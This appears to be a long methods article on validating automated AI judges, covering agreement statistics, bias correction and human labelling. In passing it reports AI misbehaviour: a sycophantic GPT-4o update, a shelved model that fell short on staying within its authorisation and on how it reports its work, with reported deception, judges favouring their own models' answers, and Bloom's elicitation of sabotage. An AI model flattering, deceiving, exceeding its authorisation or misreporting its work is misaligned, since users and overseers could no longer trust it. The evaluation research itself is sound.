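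Each comparison took an expert over an hour, so the team also built an automated grader from GPT-5. They validated it by measuring its agreement with experts on single comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

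The five-point difference makes the grader look closer to an expert than it is. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this statistic, and OpenAI's grader improves on that baseline by at most three quarters as much as humans do.

Agreement on single comparisons also only loosely constrains the win rate the grader reports. Suppose, ignoring ties, that experts prefer the model's work on 48 of 100 tasks and the grader disagrees with them on 34. The grader's win rate for the model would be 82% if all 34 errors favoured the model and 14% if they all favoured the professional. Real errors would partly cancel, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out by how much.

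The grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own answers. If that is the cause, the grader would overstate how close those models are to parity. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so average agreement is a poor guide to the grader's accuracy near parity. The team used experts for its headline results and does not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

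### The direction of the errors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the points for the criteria it meets add up to its score. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), HealthBench's validation data contain 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 answers on 34 shared criteria. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against those grades was 0.709, and a repeat on 3,000 of the graded answers gave 0.707.

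For each verdict ("met" or "not met"), F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision for "met" is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agree with, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 for the same purpose because it weights both verdicts equally, which makes it less sensitive than raw agreement to how common each verdict is.

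Macro-F1 is a sensible measure of accuracy on single criteria, but it is almost no use for telling whether the total score is too high or too low. In the four-system example, 55% of the 400 answers are good. Three judges could each get 94 of the 400 wrong, including the lenient judge from that example.

| Judge | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Pass rate it reports | Macro-F1 | Share of passed answers that are good |
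|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 72 | 22 | 67.5% | 0.75 | 73% |
| Even | 47 | 47 | 55% | 0.76 | 79% |
| Strict | 22 | 72 | 42.5% | 0.76 | 87% |

The reported pass rates differ by 25 points, but the macro-F1 scores are nearly identical. A HealthBench grader with a macro-F1 of 0.71 could therefore be lenient, strict or neither. To claim that a chatbot earns a certain share of the available points, a researcher also needs the average signed error, which is the grader's score minus the physicians'. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, includes the signed error in its validation, along with the mean absolute error and kappa.

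It also measures how much physicians differ. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, but their scores for a whole case differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1. A single case score is therefore rough even when a physician gives it. An average over many cases could be much more precise, provided the differences between physicians aren't all in the same direction.

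The validation also covers only some of the criteria in use. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied the HealthBench grader to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria the grader checked, only 15% were shared criteria of the kind in the validation data. Physicians had written the rest for particular conversations. The grader may be just as accurate on those, but its macro-F1 of 0.71 was measured only on the shared criteria.

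### How often does a model misbehave?

Estimating how often a model behaves harmfully is especially hard when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, an excellent result by most agreement statistics. If 1% of a model's transcripts are harmful, the judge flags 2.9%. If a new version halves the true rate to 0.5%, the judge flags 2.4%, so a 50% reduction looks like a reduction of about 15%. The judge still ranks the two versions correctly. But if the company requires a flagged rate below 1%, no model could qualify, because even a harmless one would have 2% of its transcripts flagged.

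Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, estimates such rates (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A user specifies a behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging delusions. A language model then writes scenarios to provoke the behaviour and plays them out with the model under test. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

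The team labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared them with the scores of several judges. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. A rank correlation can't validate an elicitation rate on its own, because adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but may move many transcripts across the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 7 and people score ten transcripts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the rate is 30%. If a judge scores each one a point higher, the rate becomes 50%, even though the Spearman correlation is perfect.

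Gupta and colleagues recognise this and say they care more about accuracy at the extremes than across the whole range. They grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. This is closer to the agreement needed for the elicitation rate, since the high group starts at the cut-off. But 40 transcripts are too few to validate an estimate of a rare behaviour. Even if all 40 had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%.

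Other tests of Bloom support using it to compare models. The team instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery, and Bloom's rates distinguished the altered models from the ordinary versions for nine of the ten. The ordinary model showed the tenth, self-promotion, about as often as the altered one. Bloom also ranked four Claude models for bias in their own favour in the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation.

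The elicitation rate depends heavily on the set-up. Adding one example of the behaviour raised it, and changing the model that plays out the scenarios could shift it substantially. Even the ranking of the four Claude models changed with how much reasoning the evaluating model did, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always ranked as the least biased. Gupta and colleagues say that nobody generally knows how common these behaviours are, so there is no known true rate to compare the results with. A rate of 10% in Bloom means that the behaviour appeared in 10% of scenarios designed to provoke it, so a company can't treat it as the rate its customers will see.

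### Better than the previous version

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried it in an A/B test against the previous version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

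The update had beaten a version already in service, which would normally be good evidence that it was acceptable. The comparison failed because it measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI's standard also rules out flattery and encouraging impulsive decisions, and users may like an answer that does both. Part of the training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers.

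A judge that predicted users' preferences perfectly would have made the same mistake, so better agreement with those users would not have helped. Calibrating the scores would not have helped either, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It has since added one and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model fell short on safety. In Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model had improved on "laziness" but did not meet the bar for staying within its authorisation or for how it reports its work to users.

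In the statement, Jain describes a decision made against a fixed standard with separate requirements, where improvement elsewhere could not make up for failing one of them. The statement includes no specific test or threshold and no mention of automated judges, so the case is not evidence of how well such judges work. A comparison with the model's predecessor might also have raised concern, since the Wall Street Journal reported more deception in the newer model, but a comparison alone could not have settled how much deception is too much.

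### Judges as filters

A company can also use a judge on single outputs, releasing the ones that pass and sending the rest to a person. Precision, the share of released outputs that are good, matters to its users. The company also cares about recall, the share of good outputs that it releases, because a reviewer has to spend time on every good output that the judge blocks.

Precision depends on the system as well as the judge. In the four-system example, the filter's precision is 84% for D but only 60% for A, although recall is 90% for both. If a company tested the filter on D's answers and then used it on A's, 40% of the answers it released would be bad, rather than the 16% it expected.

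Raising the cut-off makes released outputs better but rejects more good ones. For example, the simple judge from the discussion of tuned systems gives each answer a score equal to its quality plus an independent error with the same spread as quality. If an answer is acceptable when its quality is above average, half of all answers are acceptable.

| Share of answers released | Precision | Recall |
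|---|---|---|
| Top 50% by score | 75% | 75% |
| Top 20% | 90% | 36% |
| Top 10% | 95% | 19% |

This judge ranks systems perfectly when it has enough answers. But to filter answers so that 95% of those released are acceptable, it has to block four out of five acceptable ones.

Releasing a fixed share of answers doesn't guarantee their quality, even though it seems to need only rank agreement. If the system's average quality falls by one standard deviation, only about 62% of its top 10% of answers will be acceptable. A fixed cut-off at the score that used to mark the top 10% would release only about 2% of answers, and just over 80% of those would be acceptable. A fixed cut-off therefore protects better against changes in quality, but only if the judge's scores keep the same meaning.

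Translation researchers began testing metrics in this way because correlations were hard to turn into decisions. In *Beyond Correlation* (2024), Stefano Perrella and colleagues treated metrics as classifiers that separate good translations from bad ones, for uses such as filtering training data and choosing among candidate translations. They reported precision, recall and F-scores. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), Sweta Agrawal and colleagues asked whether metrics could recognise translations in which experts had found no errors. The metrics often scored translations too high or too low, and were least sensitive to differences between good translations.

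The Matthews correlation coefficient, which WMT uses for its 2026 task on error-free translations, has the same limitation as macro-F1. The coefficient is 0.53, 0.53 and 0.55 for the lenient, even and strict judges in the earlier table, but 27% of the translations the lenient judge passes are bad, compared with 13% for the strict judge. A publisher that sends out translations unread would want the strict judge. An agency whose editors check every translation that fails might prefer the lenient judge, because it blocks only 22 good translations, compared with 72 for the strict judge.

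## How should a judge be validated for the decision it will serve?

A validation study should begin with the decision, because the decision determines which answers people need to mark and what to calculate from their marks. An agreement rate from whatever labelled data are available is of little use, because the judge's errors could all favour one side, as they could with the GDPval grader. Such errors can reverse a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with people on a share *r* of each system's answers, its order is guaranteed only for systems whose pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement.

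| Decision | Answers that people should mark | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two systems, or deciding what the better one is worth | Both systems' answers to the same questions | The judge's bias on each system, and the corrected gap |
| Ranking many systems | Answers from several systems, including close rivals | Reversed pairs, Kendall's tau and the bias on each system |
| Clearing a fixed standard | A random sample from the system that has to clear it | The average signed error and the corrected pass rate |
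| Filtering single outputs | That system's outputs, both passed and blocked | Precision and recall at the cut-off |
| Training | Several answers to each prompt from the model in training | How often the judge picks the best answer, or how well its gaps match people's, depending on the training method |

Suppose a company has to choose between C and D from the four-system example. If people mark 200 answers from each system, the 95% interval around D's corrected lead of ten points is about ±9 points. If the company ignored the judge and compared the human pass rates on the same 400 answers, the interval would also be about ±9 points. A validation study for a single comparison therefore takes about as much human marking as comparing the systems by hand. The study is worthwhile when the company will use the judge again, on more questions or more systems.

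### Which uncertainty to report

Every statistic in the table needs an interval, which researchers usually get by resampling the data many times and recalculating the statistic. Resampling the questions is enough for a claim about these four systems, but for a claim about untested systems, the researcher has to resample the systems as well.

In the example, the judge's bias is 20, 15, 10 and 5 points on the four systems. If people marked 10,000 answers from each system, these figures would be nearly exact. But the standard 95% prediction interval for a fifth system's bias, assuming the biases are roughly normal, would still run from about −10 to +35 points. More answers from the same four systems would not narrow it. A rank correlation is just as uncertain when there are few systems, as the translation contests showed.

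Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling whole answers rather than single verdicts when a judge checks several criteria for each answer. Misreading an answer can affect the verdict on every criterion, so treating the verdicts as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

### One statistic per question

*BenGER*, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, chose its statistics this way. Three human reviewers graded each of 45 solutions to 15 exam cases. Each case had one solution from a person working unaided, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. The paper compared the reviewers' average grade for each solution with the judge's grade.

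| Question | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the judge's grades rise and fall with people's? | Pearson's correlation | 0.76 |
| Is the judge too generous or too harsh overall? | Mean bias | −0.01 points out of 100 |
| How far off is a typical grade? | Mean absolute error | 10.8 points |
| Do they agree on who passes? | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 |
| How reliable is the human average? | Intraclass correlation | 0.84 |

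The judge's average grade is almost exactly right, although a typical single grade is off by nearly 11 points.

However, none of these statistics tests the benchmark's main result, which is a ranking of 12 AI systems. Only 15 of the 45 solutions came from language models, far too few to rank the systems by human judgment. Five other judges ranked the systems much as the main judge did, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, but they could share its errors.

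For pass/fail verdicts, the usual correlation coefficients are equal, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting only one of them, along with accuracy, kappa and the confusion matrix. The matrix matters most because readers can calculate the other statistics from it and see whether the judge is lenient or strict.

The coefficients no longer coincide once the judge may decline to grade an answer. Suppose it declines to grade 30 of 100 answers and is right on 63 of the other 70. Its accuracy is 90% if we exclude the 30, but 78% if we count them as fails and 15 of them really are bad. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on automated judges and found that the papers rarely stated such choices.

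### Correcting a pass rate

If the judge's error rates are known, its pass rate can be corrected. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula inverts the one for the judged pass rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The judge in the example has a sensitivity *s* of 0.9 and a false-positive rate *f* of 0.4. It passes 65% of system B's answers, and the correction (0.65 − 0.4)/0.5 gives 50%, the true rate. But when system A's bad answers become fluent, the judge passes 78% of A's answers. The correction then gives (0.78 − 0.4)/0.5, or 76%, although people would pass only 40%. It barely helps because it assumes a false-positive rate of 0.4, and for A that rate is now 0.7.

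Applying the same correction to every system also can't repair a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from each pass rate and divides by the same positive number, which leaves the order unchanged. It can fix only the levels of the pass rates and the gaps between them, and if the order is wrong, it makes the wrong gap look larger.

In Fiedler's comparison on biology questions, where the raw scores ranked the weaker model higher, a shared correction more than doubled the error. These are the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, with Mistral Large as the judge:

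| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

For Qwen's answers, the judge's *s* − *f* was 0.38, and dividing the raw gap by 0.38 gives −33. For Gemma's answers, it was only 0.09, so the judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Estimating the error rates separately removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to use, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies sampling error.

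Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each system, and the difference between systems, before sharing a correction. This would have given a clear warning on biology. On mathematics, the difference between the systems was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models' true scores were only 0.3 points apart. A non-significant difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that a correction can be shared when systems are close.

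### What the correction costs

The labels add their own uncertainty, so Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both the judged answers and the labelled ones. In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, and about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That interval is unusually narrow because the judge passes 30% of answers, which corresponds to a true pass rate of zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero.

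For system B in our example, correcting the judge's results with 100 labelled good answers and 100 labelled bad ones would give about 50% ± 11 points, even with unlimited judged answers. If people marked 200 of B's answers directly, the interval would be ±7 points. The correction becomes worthwhile when several systems share it. With four systems, 200 direct labels would leave 50 for each, giving an interval of about ±14 points. The shared correction would still give about ±11 for B, but only under the assumption that failed for system A.

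Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human-only labelling on Chatbot Arena votes, assuming the same number of human labels for both methods. No judge did better than the labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Under their formula, a judge with equal error rates on good and bad answers must be right about 85% of the time before it can help. GPT-4.1 mini met the formula's condition for helping on AlpacaEval.

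### Labels from the same system

Prediction-powered inference avoids assuming that error rates carry over from one system to another. People mark a random sample of the system's own answers, and the estimate is

judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers from the fluent system A. On another 200 answers, people pass 83 and the judge passes 158, so the human pass rate is lower by (158 − 83)/200, or 37.5 points. Subtracting this from 78% gives an estimate of 40.5%, compared with a true rate of 40%.

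But people passed 41.5% of the 200 answers, which is already a good estimate. The judge's scores only help if they reduce the random error in that figure, and here they increase it. The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − its average on the labelled ones)

With λ = 1, this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0, it does not use the judge's scores. The best λ is roughly the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, which is 0.55 for B and 0.28 for the fluent A.

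| | System B | System A, with fluent bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 40% |
| Judge's pass rate | 65% | 78% |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 50% | 76% |
| Prediction-powered inference, on average | 50% | 40% |
| Standard error with 200 human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error with the judge at full weight | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error with the judge at its best weight | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |

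Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference requires the labelled and unlabelled answers to come from the same distribution. If people marked A's answers last month and its pass rate has changed since, prediction-powered inference will be biased, while the Rogan–Gladen correction will still be right if the judge's error rates are the same. So the choice between them depends on whether the judge's error rates across systems or one system's mix of good and bad answers is more likely to stay constant.

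### How many labels can a judge save?

For pass/fail scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that if people mark a random sample, no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Each human label combined with the judge's scores is then worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge, where ρ is the item-level correlation between judge and people. For system B, ρ² is 0.27, so 200 labels are worth at most about 276.

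They then consider a judge that is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, meaning that its agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the system's pass rate. ρ² is then at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many answers it scores.

For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge agrees with people on 90, so each makes ten errors. At best, the judge catches all ten of the system's failures and wrongly fails ten good answers, so only half of its fail verdicts are correct. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. At worst, the judge passes every answer, which also gives 90% agreement but saves no human labels.

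In experiments with 2024 models, the saving exceeded one half when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It did so in only one other case, and only slightly, when the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it may be when the judge has a detailed answer key, or when a company uses a frontier model to judge a small, cheap one. It matters most to a laboratory testing a new model that may be better than any available judge.

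Newer methods try to use labels more selectively. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests whether an updated model is worse than the old one and collects labels only where they disagree, since agreements can't change the difference in their performance. A judge helps choose which disagreements to label, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so a bad judge only wastes labels. This should work well for models that output categories, but it should save fewer labels for chatbots, because two versions rarely write the same answer.

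*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. The groups would have to differ in whatever misleads the judge. For example, grouping system A's answers by topic would not remove an error caused by fluent writing.

Some researchers try to avoid human labels by combining judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give more weight to judges that separate systems more clearly. In their simulations, treating unequal judges as equal made the intervals shrink around a biased ranking as data accumulated. But their weights measure how well each judge fits the judges' combined ranking, so they would not reveal a preference that most of the judges share. More efficient data collection doesn't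 remove bias either. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, when the judge's bias was left uncorrected, choosing comparisons more cleverly raised the share of the top models found from 0.50 to only 0.51.

### Noise in the human labels

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Suppose human markers are right on 90% of pass/fail verdicts and a judge is right on 85%, with independent errors. The judge will agree with a marker on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78% of answers, so it looks worse than it is. Two such markers would agree with each other on 82%. A judge that was right on 98% would agree with each marker on 88%, more than the markers agree with each other. If the judge and the markers make the same mistakes, such as preferring long answers, the judge will instead look better than it is.

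Careful marking can greatly change the human labels used as a reference. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that experts scoring news summaries for the SummEval benchmark reached a kappa of only 0.41 in their first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, but 0.71 after a second round. The same judge could look quite different against each set of expert labels. The first set was clearly too noisy to distinguish between good judges, though higher agreement doesn't prove that the second set is more accurate.

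Judges also add noise, because their verdicts can change between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times on the same MT-Bench comparisons, and the most consistent, Qwen3 32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Turning off the randomness did not make the judges more accurate. On a test of factual consistency in summaries, Qwen3 averaged 79.4% on single runs, 79.2% with randomness off and 80.6% with a majority vote of three runs. A team should therefore validate the judge in the form it will use, since results for a majority vote don't apply to a single run.

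### Items with several defensible ratings

Sometimes raters disagree because more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, with response sets, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. Forced choices hide how people settle borderline cases, and a judge may settle them differently without misunderstanding anything.

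Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and 40 could go either way. People call the 40 harmless when they are forced to choose. One judge gets all 60 clear cases right but calls the 40 toxic, so it agrees with people on 60 comments. Another judge gets ten clear cases wrong but calls the 40 harmless, so it agrees on 90. Under the usual validation, we would choose the second judge, although it is the only one that gets clear cases wrong.

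Guerdan and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with five commercial models rating the toxicity of online comments. The judge that the usual validation selected performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. Their approach separates three things that a forced choice mixes together: the options raters would consistently endorse, lapses of attention, and how raters pick when they find several options reasonable. It assumes that the available human data contain only forced choices, so it has to estimate what raters would have said if they had not been forced to pick one option. The 34% therefore depends partly on that estimate and on their definition of good performance.

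When a judge will filter comments, Guerdan and colleagues measure how often it makes the same allow-or-block decision as people. When it will estimate how common toxicity is, they measure the difference between the judge's rate of toxic labels and the human rate. Both measures require a policy on borderline comments, such as treating a comment as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label. If a platform wants to remove anything that a reasonable person could call toxic, the first judge in the example is exactly right. The simplest precaution is to design the labeling task so that raters give every acceptable answer or have an option such as "maybe".

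### Can the judge replace an annotator?

If the decision is whether to stop hiring annotators, the judge should be compared with a human annotator rather than with a perfect reference. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
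2. Calculate each one's share of successes. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human work.
3. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer on 20, the annotator is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 75% and the annotator's is 80%. With ε at 0.15, the p-value is about 0.07 and the judge doesn't win. Raising ε to 0.20 lowers the p-value to about 0.01, and the judge wins, before correction for multiple tests. Because the choice of ε can change the outcome, researchers need to set it before they see the results. A judge can also pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

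For nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed, but the team tried up to four kinds of prompt with each model, so one success per dataset is weaker evidence than it seems. *BenGER* shows why the choice of items matters. Its main judge beat 60% of the reviewers on solutions written by people and none on solutions written by AI, which the benchmark is meant to grade. But each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 solutions, and the 95% interval for the 60% figure is 15% to 95%, so both results are uncertain.

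The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree. In the physics study, human markers ranked the essays in almost unrelated orders. If five markers' scores are independent and normally distributed, a judge that gives every essay the average mark will, about 75% of the time, be closer to the other four markers than the fifth marker is. It would pass easily without reading the essays. Passing also doesn't show that the judge treats systems alike, because the test pools the items.

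### When people are wrong

For some decisions, the judge needs to predict people's verdicts. A company may want to know which replies its users will choose, for example, and a judge that favors accuracy more than users do will predict those choices poorly. If the company instead wants correct answers, users' choices are only evidence of which answers are correct, and the judge may be right when it disagrees with users.

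An expert can settle such cases, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the judge. Suppose the judge and the markers disagree on 120 of 1,000 answers, and the expert sides with the markers on 70 and with the judge on 50. The judge seems to have made 70 errors and the markers 50. But the expert should also check some of the answers on which the judge and the markers agreed. If 4 out of 200 of those verdicts are wrong, there are probably about 18 shared errors among all 880, which raises the totals to about 88 for the judge and 68 for the markers.

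Human errors matter more as systems improve. If a system is right 97% of the time and human markers misjudge 5% of both correct and incorrect answers, they will pass only about 92% of its answers, and nearly two thirds of the answers they fail will be correct. A perfect judge would then appear about five points too lenient, and adjusting it to match these markers would make it less accurate.

### When to validate again

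A judge that was valid for earlier systems can fail on a new one, even if the judge hasn't changed. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank systems in exactly the reverse order once they are better than the judge. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. System X is right on those 80 and 5 more, and system Y is right on those 80 and 15 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and all the other answers right, so it gives X 95% and Y 85%, although Y is the better system. The same judge could have ranked weaker systems perfectly when it was validated.

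A team should therefore have people label some of each new system's answers, and repeat the check after any change to the judge, its prompt or the kind of questions. In the four-system example, 50 labelled answers would give a 95% interval of about ±13 points for the judge's bias. That bias rose from 20 to 38 points when system A's bad answers became fluent. Fifty answers would usually reveal a change that large, but detecting a five-point change would take several hundred.
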